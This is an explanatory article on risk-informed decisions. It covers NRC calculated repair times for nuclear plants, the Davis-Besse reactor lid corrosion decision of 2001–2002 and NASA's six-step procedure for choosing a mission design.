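Operators could already ask the NRC for more time. By 2007 South Texas had a 14-day limit for repairing a diesel generator. Other operators have asked for a one-time extension. In October 2025, according to PolicyRisk (2025), which summarizes federal notices, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio requested a 15-day limit to cover 13 days of work on a transformer. Such requests suit planned work but are little help when a pump fails unexpectedly.

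### Accumulated risk

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote a guideline, NEI 06-09, that lets plants calculate a longer repair time for themselves. The NRC approved it on May 17, 2007. The method uses accumulated risk, which is a risk rate multiplied by the time spent at that rate. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year accumulates a core damage probability of about 1 in 120,000 over a month.

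The plant's staff rerun the PRA with the missing equipment marked as unavailable. They subtract the normal core damage frequency from the result to find the increase, and then calculate

allowed time = accumulated-risk limit ÷ increase in core damage frequency.

Staff calculate how long the repair can take before the added probability of core damage reaches 1 in 100,000. They do a similar calculation for large early releases, and the shorter of the two times applies. Whatever the result, the repair may take no more than 30 days.

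The fixed time remains the starting point. If it is 72 hours, for example, and the crew cannot finish by then, staff must calculate the longer time before the 72 hours are up. Both times are counted from the discovery of the fault, so calculating late does not give the crew more time. If other equipment fails or returns to service, staff must recalculate within 12 hours, or sooner if one of the fixed limits is shorter. The NRC's reviewers first considered 24 hours for this step but settled on 12, roughly one shift.

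South Texas keeps a database of precalculated results for about 20,000 combinations of unavailable equipment. If a combination is missing, an on-call engineer calculates the result. Other plants use software that solves the model on demand.

The plant must also take compensating measures once it reaches a tenth of the accumulated-risk limit, or earlier if it expects to reach that level during planned work. Thadani's *South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2*, the NRC's draft evaluation of the plant's request, lists examples for when a diesel generator is out of service. The plant could check the condition of the electrical grid, postpone work in the switchyard, and avoid maintenance on the remaining diesels or on the steam-driven pump needed in a blackout.

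### A failed diesel generator

Suppose that a plant normally has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and that losing one diesel generator raises it to 1 in 10,000. The increase is 9 in 100,000 a year, so the plant reaches the limit after

0.00001 ÷ 0.00009 = 0.11 years, or about 41 days.

The 30-day cap is shorter, so it decides the matter. Compensating measures must start after about 4 days.

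If a second fault raises the frequency to 5 in 10,000 a year, the allowed time falls to about 7 days. The table compares these cases with a minor fault that only doubles the normal frequency.

| | Minor fault | Diesel out | Diesel and second fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage events per 100,000 reactor-years | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Increase over normal | 1 | 9 | 49 |
| Time until compensating measures | 37 days | 4 days | 18 hours |
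| Time until the accumulated-risk limit | 365 days | 41 days | 7 days |
| Allowed repair time | 30 days | 30 days | 7 days |

The 7 days apply only if both faults began together. If the second fault came on day 20 of the diesel repair, the plant would already have used about half of its limit and have less than four days left. Fixed limits set separately for each system would not account for this interaction.

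The cap gives little protection against errors in the diesel calculation. If the true increase in risk were more than about 1.4 times the estimate, the plant would exceed the limit before day 30. For the minor fault, the true increase could be 12 times the estimate before that happened. The cap also stops a plant from running indefinitely without equipment that its license requires.

A fixed limit of 14 days would require the reactor to shut down on day 14. Running until day 30 instead would add a core damage probability of about 4 in a million. At $500 billion per accident, the expected loss is about $2 million, while the 16 extra days of electricity are worth about $16 million to the owner. Counting the risk of the shutdown itself would strengthen the case for running, but people living nearby share the accident risk without sharing the revenue.

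For serious faults, the accumulated-risk limit is stricter than the cost comparison. If running the reactor is worth $1 million a day, that value would outweigh the expected loss until the added risk reached about 73 in 100,000 a year. The limit would allow only five days of running at that level.

### What the reviewers asked

The NRC spent six years reviewing one calculation about insulation at South Texas. For repairs while a reactor runs, plant staff may produce a new calculation within hours, and the NRC does not approve each result, so its reviewers had to be satisfied with the model and the procedure in advance.

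South Texas applied in August 2004 and resubmitted its application in June 2006. Its PRA covered fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds as well as faults inside the plant. An industry team had reviewed the model in 2002, and NRC staff visited the site in June 2006. The company had completed the fire model, the oldest part, in 1989 and updated it in 1992 and 1994. In 2007 the NRC had no endorsed standard for judging it, so the staff examined it directly and accepted it, as Sandia National Laboratories had in 1991. Sandia's reasons included the physical separation of the plant's safety systems, most of which have three or four parallel trains. Many other reactors have only two, so South Texas was a relatively easy case for a pilot.

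During their visit, the staff found that the PRA did not fully cover some of the equipment on the company's list, according to the NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk* (2007). The company had to leave those items out until it improved the model. Its uncertainty analysis was not ready either, so the staff could review only the plan for it.

Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, asked how the company dealt with large uncertainties, and a company representative replied that it made conservative assumptions. Such assumptions are sensible when the goal is to avoid overstating the allowed time. They are less helpful for comparing configurations, because a conservative assumption about one system can make another look relatively unimportant.

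When one diesel generator fails, the others may have the same defect and be at risk of common-cause failure, but the guideline does not require staff to shorten the allowed repair time while they investigate. If there were a 1 in 10 chance of a shared defect, and the core damage frequency with that defect were 2 in 1,000 a year, the average frequency would be 2.9 in 10,000 a year. Accounting for this risk would cut the allowed time from 30 days to 13.

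The NRC staff considered the existing rules adequate because operators must already check whether a fault affects similar equipment. The guideline also requires them to consider extra precautions during the check. This is reasonable if the check is quick. In this example, each day the check takes adds a core damage probability of about 5 in 10 million, a twentieth of the limit. After two weeks, the plant would have exceeded the limit without the operators knowing.

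Apostolakis also questioned how the method fits with Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC wrote for permanent changes. The limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each repair period, so a plant could stay within it every time and still accumulate a lot of risk over the years. The guideline requires plants to periodically add up the risk from their extensions and compare the total with the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. In the diesel example, a plant that extended the repair from 14 to 30 days three times in one year would add a risk of about 12 in a million, above the guide's normal limit of 10 in a million.

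Another committee member, Said Abdel-Khalik, asked whether the analysis had shown any of the existing fixed times to be too long. South Texas had found none, although some very short ones seemed needlessly strict. The NRC staff had considered abolishing the fixed times but decided against it, partly because a plant might discover an error in the calculation tool and immediately need another rule to follow.

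NRC staff also disagreed about whether plants should be able to take credit for equipment that fails to meet the specifications but still works to some extent. The guideline allowed this if the PRA modeled the equipment. Under the South Texas proposal, the plant could calculate a repair time with every train of a system officially inoperable, provided that the system could still do its job. Later applications are more restrictive. *License Amendment Request to Revise Technical Specifications* (Craven, 2026), submitted to the NRC for Davis-Besse in July 2026, rules out a calculated time whenever the plant loses a safety function.

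### Use and results

Other plants were slow to follow. In March 2012 the NRC announced a standard template for operators to use in their applications. While reviewing the first applications, its staff found problems that needed more work, and the agency suspended its approval of the template in November 2016, according to the NRC's *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505*. It approved a revised version in November 2018.

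By the end of September 2025, the NRC had approved the method for 65 reactors and was reviewing applications for 6 more, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The 65 are about two thirds of the 95 reactors operating in the United States (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors*). Davis-Besse was still applying in 2026. The NRC required its owner to match each item of equipment to a function in the PRA, report the results of peer reviews, justify leaving out any source of risk, and explain how it would keep the model up to date. A newer provision also requires plants to report to the NRC before they use a newly developed PRA method to calculate repair times.

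The number of approvals does not show how often plants extend repairs, how many shutdowns they avoid, or whether their total risk has gone down. The NRC's draft evaluation for South Texas described the change as neutral to beneficial for risk. But a longer repair adds risk by itself, so this is true only if avoided shutdowns and better maintenance planning make up for it. They could well do so, although the argument for this is stronger than the published evidence. Staff who have to calculate the combined effect of every outage are less likely to take two important systems out of service together.

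According to figures Mann collected, the rules required 52 immediate shutdowns in about 1,000 reactor-years of operation between 2010 and 2020, or one every 19 reactor-years. In most of these cases the specifications gave no time for repair, so the figures do not measure how many shutdowns a longer repair time would have prevented. They do suggest that the gains from avoiding immediate shutdowns are modest at any one plant.

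### The 2026 changes

Until this year, a separate rule gave operators one hour to begin shutting down if a plant missed a repair deadline and had no other instructions, or had a combination of faults that the specifications did not cover. The one-hour limit applied however dangerous the fault was. Losing every instrument that detects coolant leaks, for example, triggered the same limit as losing most of the emergency cooling.

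Mann's 2021 draft proposed giving operators up to 24 hours, instead of one, before they had to start shutting down the reactor, if they assessed and managed the risk. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under the one-hour rule, which Mann took as a sign that, with more time, plants could often avoid starting one. This record shows that operators can fix many of these problems quickly, but not that running with them for a day is safer than starting to shut down.

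*Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* (Honcharik, 2024) describes the task force's plan to accept an added core damage probability of up to 1 in 100,000, provided that the plant took compensating measures and considered factors it could not quantify. The task force's earlier drafts had used 1 in a million. The NRC's staff asked the task force to consider a cap on instantaneous risk as well.

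Without a cap, a limit on accumulated risk could allow a very dangerous condition as long as it was brief. Over 24 hours, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow core damage frequency to increase by 365 in 100,000 a year, which is 365 times the normal frequency for the plant in the diesel example. The staff also wanted the proposal to address faults at sites where two reactors share equipment, and to explain when operators should shut down sooner than the rule required.

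The NRC approved the final version on January 13, 2026. The PWR Owners Group, an association of companies that run pressurized water reactors, summarizes it in its *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025). Operators must assess the risk and put appropriate measures in place within 6 hours. If the assessment shows that continued operation is acceptable, and the plant did not enter the condition on purpose, they have up to 24 hours from the start before they must begin a shutdown. Otherwise they must begin at the end of the 6 hours.

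The new rule requires plants to consider risk before a forced shutdown, which the old one did not. It also gives them five more hours in the most dangerous cases. If a set of faults raised the core damage frequency to 1 in 100 a year, those five hours would add about 6 in a million to the probability of core damage. That is more than half the limit for an entire repair, so the rule depends on operators shutting down early when the danger is obvious.

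Plants are adopting the change quickly. The NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026) became public in May. Rivera-Varona (2026) noted in *Weekly Information Report* that NRC staff and the task force discussed the change's "successful rapid implementation" on August 6. It is too early to tell whether the change has reduced shutdowns or risk.

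Participants at the same meeting discussed extending the 30-day cap on calculated repair times. In the diesel example, a longer cap would allow at most 11 more days before the plant reached the accumulated-risk limit. The minor fault could last for up to a year without reaching that limit. A longer cap would therefore matter most for equipment rated as unimportant in the PRA, where a mistake in the model could go unnoticed for longest. The case for extending the cap depends on how accurate the plants' models are and whether the NRC keeps some fixed maximum.

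## Davis-Besse: a delayed reactor shutdown

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo, Ohio. In the fall of 2001, NRC staff suspected that nozzles in the reactor's lid had cracked, and they drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of the year. The agency then agreed to let the owner, FirstEnergy, run the plant until February 16, 2002. In early March, workers found that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through the six-inch steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the cooling water.

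The NRC had evaluated the delay using Regulatory Guide 1.174, which it later applied at South Texas, and an estimate of the added risk. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal investigator, reconstructed the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did the same in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

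### Cracks in the nozzles

The lid is an 80-ton steel cap bolted to the top of the reactor vessel. At Davis-Besse, 69 nozzles pass through it, most of them for the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The nozzles are made of alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack after years in hot water. A crack along the length of a nozzle lets water leak out, but a crack around the nozzle is more dangerous because the pressure in the vessel could eject the nozzle and leave a hole two to four inches wide. The emergency cooling would then have to keep the fuel from melting.

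In the spring of 2001, large cracks were found around several nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The NRC and the industry ranked the country's 69 pressurized water reactors by how closely their age and temperature resembled Oconee's. Five reactors already had known cracks, and seven more, including Davis-Besse, were highly susceptible. In August the NRC asked the owners of these 12 reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why their plants would continue to meet the rules until the inspections were done.

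Crews can inspect the nozzles only when the reactor is off. The NRC's staff chose December 31 to give owners five months to plan a shutdown and share the few specialists and sets of equipment available. The date had no scientific basis, which later weakened the staff's position.

### Choosing a shutdown date

By the middle of November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an inspection or an agreed date for one. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refueling shutdown at the end of March. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, could strain the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio, and would expose inspectors to more radiation. It also argued that its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 showed that the lid was sound. The NRC's staff found the inspection photographs too poor to support this.

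According to GAO, FirstEnergy spent about $23 million on replacement power during a 42-day refueling in 2000, or $550,000 a day. At that rate, replacement power for a separate three-week inspection would have cost roughly $11.5 million.

On November 16, the director of the NRC's reactor office sent the agency's top manager a draft order to shut the plant down by December 31. The director wrote that without the inspections, "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured". All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and three had cracks running around a nozzle. The NRC's lawyers had no objection to the order. The agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down before, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

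The draft reached the commissioners on November 21. Their assistants asked why running the plant on January 5 would be worse than running it on December 31, and the staff had no good answer. With a hazard like this one, each extra week adds a similar amount of risk, so no single date separates safe from unsafe. The staff defended the date instead of asking whether each extra week was worth its added risk.

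On November 27, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to refuel early, on February 16, the earliest date it could get new fuel. Until then it would lower the reactor's water temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, do less maintenance on safety systems, and assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

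One NRC official told GAO that these measures were "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff considered it valuable to assign an operator, but learned after the decision that FirstEnergy meant to give the task to someone with other duties.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on November 28 to decide whether to accept the offer or issue the order. According to the Inspector General, they voted twice. In the first vote, three people voted for the order. For the second vote, the manager running the meeting asked whether a nozzle ejection or other serious event was likely before February 16, and everyone agreed that it was unlikely.

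The two votes set different standards. The draft order required FirstEnergy to show that the nozzles were sound, but in the second vote, staff could object only if they expected an accident. A staff member could reasonably consider an accident unlikely and still want the plant inspected. The three dissenters told the director they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and the NRC accepted the offer on December 4.

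### Which principles the plant met

The NRC had no specific procedure for ordering a shutdown when it suspected a hazard but could not prove a violation. Its staff turned to Regulatory Guide 1.174, although the guide was meant for license changes. They asked whether Davis-Besse would satisfy its five principles if the plant kept running without an inspection. Their answers changed over three months, and the NRC's later account differed again.

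| Principle | Staff view, mid-September 2001 | Staff view, late November 2001 | NRC's written explanation, December 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets regulations | Met | Probably not met | Met |
| Defense in depth | Not met | Not explicitly met | Met |
| Safety margins | Not met | Not explicitly met | Met |
| Small increase in risk | Not met | Met | Met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Not met | Not addressed |

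In September the staff objected mainly that the required inspections were inadequate. Inspectors did not have to remove the insulation above the lid, so they could not see every nozzle. The NRC therefore could not confirm the defense in depth, the margins or the monitoring. The staff also considered the risk estimate highly uncertain and close to an unacceptable level.

By the end of November, the staff expected the plant to clearly meet only one principle, that any increase in risk be small. On paper, the decision therefore rested on the risk estimate, which is close to risk-based decision making. But NRC officials disagreed about the estimate's role. Some told GAO that they had relied largely on it, one had ignored it, and another had favored the shutdown order because the data on cracks were too limited for a good estimate.

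The NRC's rules required a record of how it reached the decision, but the staff could not give the Inspector General any notes of the November 28 meeting or a list of who attended. They wrote their explanation a year later, after an internal review found that it was missing. They wrote that margins were adequate because even the largest cracks found at other plants had left the nozzles far from failing, and that defense in depth was sufficient because all three barriers against a release, including the reactor vessel, were intact. They did not say whether the plant met the monitoring principle. In 2004 the NRC told GAO that monitoring was not relevant to a decision that covered only six weeks. The explanation was meant to record the staff's reasoning in 2001, but when they wrote it they had known about the hole in the lid for nine months.

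### The dispute over the risk estimate

The NRC multiplied two numbers. It estimated that a nozzle would fail and open a medium-sized hole about 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. It took from FirstEnergy the probability that such an accident would damage the core, 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. The increase in core damage frequency was therefore

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year,

or 54 in a million reactor-years. This roughly doubled the plant's normal frequency, which was between 40 and 66 in a million. The staff treated the seven-week delay as a tenth of a year and got an added core damage probability of about 5 in a million. With the exact period of 47 days, the answer is 7 in a million.

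GAO compared the yearly rate with the guide's limit of 10 in a million and concluded that the NRC had accepted about five times the risk it would normally allow. In its reply to a draft of the report, the NRC (2004) called this incorrect and said its estimate was 5 in a million per reactor-year, because the plant would run in that condition for only seven weeks of the year. The higher figure was an intermediate step that assumed a full year of operation, which nobody had considered allowing.

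GAO's consultants answered that anyone could make a risk look negligible by averaging it over a long enough period. They compared the NRC to a driver who goes 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time, keeps the car in the garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10. GAO also found no record of the averaged figure before February 2004, by which time its consultants had already challenged the estimate.

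Both sides accepted that the probability over the seven weeks was about 5 in a million. Whether that was acceptable depended on which limit they applied.

| Form of the estimate | Per million | Limit per million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate while the plant runs | 54 | 10, for license changes | Over |
| Rate averaged over the year | 5 | 10, for license changes | Under |
| Probability over seven weeks | 5 | 0.5, for relaxing technical specifications | Over |
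| Probability over seven weeks | 5 | 10, for extended repairs, from 2007 | Under |

The NRC objected that the limit of 0.5 applies only to equipment that is temporarily out of service. The same objection applies to the extended-repair limit, but that limit is the closest match because the NRC designed it for temporary conditions. At a risk of 54 in a million a year, a plant would reach it after about 68 days. The agreed delay of 47 days was within this limit, but FirstEnergy's original request for 90 days would have exceeded it.

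The result also depends on when the clock starts, which for repairs is when the plant discovers the fault. If the clock for Davis-Besse had started with the NRC's request in August, the added probability by February 16 would have been about 29 in a million, nearly three times the limit.

The NRC was right that seven weeks of exposure to the risk matter less than a year of it, and GAO was right that a limit for permanent changes is poorly suited to judging a brief condition. But neither figure was reliable enough to settle the matter. The NRC had not calculated the uncertainty, and GAO's consultants thought it would have been so large that the estimate had little value.

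At $500 billion per accident, a probability of 5 in a million gives an expected loss of $2.5 million, well below the $11.5 million cost of a separate three-week shutdown. But the margin for error was small. If the true probability had been about five times the estimate, the expected loss from delaying would have exceeded the cost of the separate shutdown.

### The cavity

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on February 16. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles, three of which leaked. Only one crack ran around a nozzle. It was about an inch long and had not gone through the wall. The cracks were less severe than the NRC's staff had assumed.

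During the repairs, workers found a cavity beside one nozzle, about five inches long and four to five inches wide. It went through the full thickness of the lid's carbon steel, leaving only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. Cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and the leaking acid had dissolved the steel. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

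According to *Regulating the NRC*, a 2002 public radio report by Ideastream, the NRC would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. In May 2004 the agency estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

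In September 2004 the NRC (2004) released a preliminary analysis under its program for studying near misses. The estimated chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown was 6 in 1,000, and varying the assumptions gave results between about 2 and 30 in 1,000. Only four American events since 1979 had higher estimates, including the accident at Three Mile Island.

The figure covers several faults. After the shutdown, FirstEnergy found that loose paint and insulation could have clogged the sump, the problem that South Texas later had to resolve, and that debris in the water could have damaged the high-pressure cooling pumps. The plant would have needed both the sump and the pumps if the lid had burst, so FirstEnergy's estimate of a 1 in 370 chance of core damage after a break was probably too low as well.

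Spreading the later estimate evenly over the year gives about 800 in a million for the seven weeks of the delay, roughly 160 times the NRC's original figure. The comparison is rough because the later estimate also includes the faulty sump and pumps. But the cavity was growing, so the last weeks were probably more dangerous than average. The disputed factor of ten is small compared with an error of this size.

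The NRC's inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years, in which case the delay prolonged an existing danger by seven weeks. In 2007 the NRC learned that Exponent Failure Analysis Associates, a firm FirstEnergy had hired for a dispute with its insurer, had concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, much of the damage might have occurred during the delay, and an inspection in December could have prevented it. The longer period is more plausible, however, because crews had been finding rust in the containment building since 1999 and FirstEnergy had a financial interest in the dispute.

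### A hazard outside the model

The NRC's estimate covered only cracks that could eject a nozzle. It left out corrosion because the staff assumed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry boric acid crystals, which do not attack steel. The six similar plants had found small amounts of dry crystals and no corrosion.

Yet the NRC had known since at least 1979 that wet boric acid corrodes carbon steel. In 1987 tests, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse measured corrosion of 0.4 inches a month, enough to go through a six-inch lid in 15 months. In 1994, NRC staff noted in an internal memo that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid. They set the matter aside because some analyses suggested that serious weakening would take at least six to nine years.

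The consultant K. N. Fleming concluded in the NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003) that earlier studies of the cracked nozzles, both probabilistic and traditional, had not adequately addressed uncertainty. Fleming wanted analysts to consider more scenarios and other ways the damage could progress, and to question whether visual inspections would catch unexpected damage. The calculation of crack growth was roughly right, so improving it would not have fixed the estimate.

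### Missing inspection data

Much of the evidence of corrosion was at the plant but did not reach the people making the decision. Unexplained leakage from the cooling system had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute, so its inspectors did not pursue the increase. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

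Boric acid also coated the air coolers in the containment building, and crews cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-colored deposits on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs and told GAO that he would not have recognized their importance.

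FirstEnergy could see the lid only through five-by-seven-inch openings. For more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, it had put off a modification that would have improved the view. In 2000 its crews restarted the plant without removing all the boric acid, although the company recorded the cleaning as complete.

In its reply, the NRC stressed that the law requires owners to give it complete and accurate information. Its internal review had found inconsistencies in what FirstEnergy submitted in 2001 and concluded that better information might have led to the discovery a few months earlier. GAO agreed that the owner had this duty but pointed out that the NRC already knew about many of the warning signs and could have asked about the rest.

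The staff made some allowance for the missing data by giving FirstEnergy credit only for the 1996 inspection, which raised the calculated chance of a nozzle failure. But they adjusted only the risk from cracks. They believed the boric acid on the lid had come from leaking joints above it, so they did not treat the deposits as a possible danger to the steel.

### No criteria for a shutdown

An owner who wants to change a license must show that the change is safe, but at Davis-Besse nobody had settled whether the owner had to prove the reactor was safe or the NRC had to prove it was not. A reactor must shut down if water leaks through the vessel or its nozzles, but finding such a leak required shutting the reactor down. The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would act. The director of the reactor office told investigators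 that he had never intended to issue the shutdown order because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis for it.

Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected both points on behalf of the commissioners in a memo to the Inspector General. Meserve (2003) wrote that no senior staff member remembered the director raising such doubts. He also said the agency did not need proof of a leak, because the draft order was based on a potentially hazardous condition.

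Regulatory Guide 1.174 gave the staff no rule for weighing its principles against one another and no instructions for a plant that failed some of them. Managers could therefore claim to have followed the guide whether they trusted the estimate or ignored it.

The Inspector General also found that the NRC made the decision largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found no records that could support either side. The NRC was entitled to consider cost, but it left no record of how much weight it gave cost, so outsiders could not check whether it had put safety first.

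### The NRC's defense

Meserve called most of the Inspector General's findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". In his account, the NRC had always allowed owners to justify a date after December 31, and the staff drafted the order only in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. He said the relevant experts unanimously saw no significant safety concern in waiting until February 16, and that the inspection confirmed their predictions about the cracks. He conceded that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's measures, but considered it unfair to judge them by corrosion they did not know about.

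Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same inspection. NIRS, an antinuclear group, argued that the inspection had vindicated the staff members who wanted the order, because it found the cracks and leaks they had predicted. Both readings are partly right, because the staff correctly predicted that no nozzle would come loose in seven weeks and correctly suspected that the plant was breaking the rule against leaks.

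GAO faulted the NRC's process but not necessarily the decision itself, given what the agency knew and that no accident followed. That judgment is fair to the individual staff members but too generous to the NRC as an organization, which had had the relevant knowledge about boric acid for years.

The staff's September objections would have led to a better decision than the risk estimate did. The staff objected because nobody had properly inspected the nozzles, a concern that was valid even without knowing what was wrong with the lid. A December inspection would have found the corrosion by accident, as the February one did, but only after years of damage.

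### LIC-504

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, stating which factors to consider, how much weight to give each, and what quality of evidence to require. The NRC disagreed at first, replying that its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations and that its most senior managers would decide the rare unclear cases.

It later wrote a procedure anyway, LIC-504. Franovich, who directed the risk assessment division in the NRC's reactor office, explains in *Making Effective Decisions in Using Defense in Depth, Safety Margins, and Risk* that the agency created it in response to GAO's recommendations. Under LIC-504, a team first decides whether the NRC must act promptly, for example by ordering a shutdown or requiring extra precautions. It then prepares options for managers using the best information available. The team makes conservative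 assumptions where information is missing and relies on monitoring to deal with the remaining uncertainty. A revision in 2020 added guidance on workers' radiation exposure and on when to alert other plants.

The NRC used LIC-504 after a derecho, a widespread and violent windstorm, struck the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in 2020. The storm cut off outside power and threatened the emergency supply of cooling water, a combination the agency's risk models did not include. A team considered whether other plants needed immediate orders, and the agency shared the findings with the industry and updated its models.

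Another team used the procedure to assess explosive electrical faults in equipment that contains aluminum. It concluded that the plants were safe but that such faults were a credible hazard, and it developed options for dealing with them.

The instruction to make conservative assumptions addresses one of the failures at Davis-Besse. It would have given a team in 2001 reason to assume the worst about nozzles that nobody had inspected properly. The team might still have missed the corrosion, because the staff did not know that they lacked information about the steel. In both later cases, the hazard was already known when the team began its work.

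## Choosing a space mission design: NASA's six steps

The nuclear cases involved existing plants whose owners wanted to depart from a rule or a schedule, but NASA often has to choose between designs before anyone has built them. NASA added risk-informed decision making to its risk management directive in December 2008. The *NASA Risk-Informed Decision Making Handbook* (Dezfuli, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) sets out a six-step procedure intended for major choices by NASA staff, such as a mission's basic design or whether to make or buy a component.

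NASA defines risk more broadly than the nuclear industry does, as the chance of falling short of a stated goal for safety, technical performance, cost or schedule. A budget overrun is a risk under this definition, just as an explosion is. The handbook is meant to keep programs from promising more than their resources allow and from choosing a design without understanding its risks.

Its running example is an invented mission to put a scientific spacecraft into orbit around "Planet X".

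### Objectives and options

In the first step, the team asks everyone with a stake in the mission what they want from it. For Planet X, these are planetary scientists, Earth scientists, NASA offices that want to keep their staff and facilities, and environmental groups. The environmental groups worry that the spacecraft, which would carry plutonium to generate electricity, could contaminate the planet if it crashed.

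The team breaks these wishes down into measurable objectives and gives each a performance measure, a number that shows how well an option achieves it. Some measures have a limit that every option must meet. The Planet X mission must be ready within 55 months to catch its launch window, cost no more than $500 million, collect at least 6 months of data, and have no more than a 0.1 percent chance of contaminating the planet.

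Some objectives, such as political support, have no natural unit of measurement. A team could rate support on a five-point scale or count the interested groups that attend its status meetings. The count is easier to verify but can mislead, because opponents attend meetings too. Objectives should describe what people want, not a particular way of getting it. A team that adopted "minimize slag" as an objective, for example, would be assuming a solid-fuel rocket before comparing it with other kinds.

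"Minimize risk" should also be left off the list, because each measure already carries its own risk of a shortfall and a separate entry would count that risk twice.

In the second step, the team lists the options. The Planet X spacecraft could slow down at its destination by firing an engine or by using drag from the planet's atmosphere, a newer technique called aerocapture. It could carry basic or better instruments, and it could launch on a small, medium or large rocket. That makes 12 combinations. From rough weight estimates, the team finds that only one size of rocket suits each combination of braking method and instruments, so it drops eight options and keeps four.

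A team should start with a broad list of options, because nobody will analyze an option that is missing from it. The team can drop an option at this stage if it breaks a limit or is worse than another option on every measure. A 2004 study of how to service or dispose of the Hubble Space Telescope began with 34 ideas. One was to do nothing, but the falling telescope would then have had about a 1 in 250 chance of causing a casualty, while NASA's standard is less than 1 in 10,000.

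### Analyzing the risks

The third step is to choose methods of analysis. Early in a project, analysts may only be able to compare a design with similar past ones. Later they can use detailed fault trees, simulations and tests. The effort should match the stakes, and all the models must use the same inputs. The Planet X team builds four models, for contamination, data, schedule and cost, several of which use the same figures for the spacecraft's weight and the rocket's reliability.

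In the fourth step, the analysts run the models, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from the likely range of each uncertain input and calculates all the performance measures. It repeats this thousands of times, which gives a range of outcomes for each option. Running the models together preserves the links between measures, such as the tendency of late projects to be expensive.

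Correlations between the options' outcomes also matter. Suppose two designs are identical except for one part that makes the second slightly better. Their ranges of predicted performance may overlap almost completely, even though the second does better in every simulation run. Analysts who compared only the ranges would wrongly conclude that each design was about equally likely to be the better one.

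The analysis can stop when more of it would not change the choice. In a real study of a lunar mission that needed two rockets, analysts had to decide which to launch first. They drew a chart showing which order was better for any pair of replacement costs, so managers could see how wrong the cost estimates would have to be to justify reconsidering the choice.

### Performance commitments

The fifth step turns each range into a single figure, the performance commitment. This is the best value that an option has no more than an agreed probability of missing. NASA calls that probability the risk tolerance. If the tolerance for cost is 20 percent, an option's commitment is the cost that it has a 20 percent chance of exceeding. Every option gets the same tolerance, so the decision maker compares commitments that the options are equally likely to miss.

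Suppose that two designs have uncertain costs that follow a bell curve. Option A costs $500 million on average, with a standard deviation of $50 million. Option B costs $480 million on average, with a standard deviation of $100 million. On a bell curve, there is a 20 percent chance of a value more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the commitments are

A: 500 + 0.84 × 50 = about $542 million

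B: 480 + 0.84 × 100 = about $564 million.

Option B is cheaper on average but makes the weaker promise.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $500 million | $480 million |
| Commitment at a 20 percent tolerance | $542 million | $564 million |
| Commitment at a 40 percent tolerance | $513 million | $505 million |
| Chance of exceeding a $550 million budget | 16 percent | 24 percent |

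The ranking reverses at a tolerance of about 34 percent. With a fixed budget of $550 million and a tolerance of 20 percent, A is acceptable and B is not.

This way of comparing options makes sense when missing a target would wreck the project. It suits an agency less well if it runs many projects and can cover one overrun with savings elsewhere. If NASA had 25 such missions with independent costs, the combined commitment would be about $12.7 billion with A and $12.4 billion with B. An agency that judged each mission separately would choose A every time and probably spend more overall. Dezfuli and colleagues advise decision makers to look at average performance as well as the commitments.

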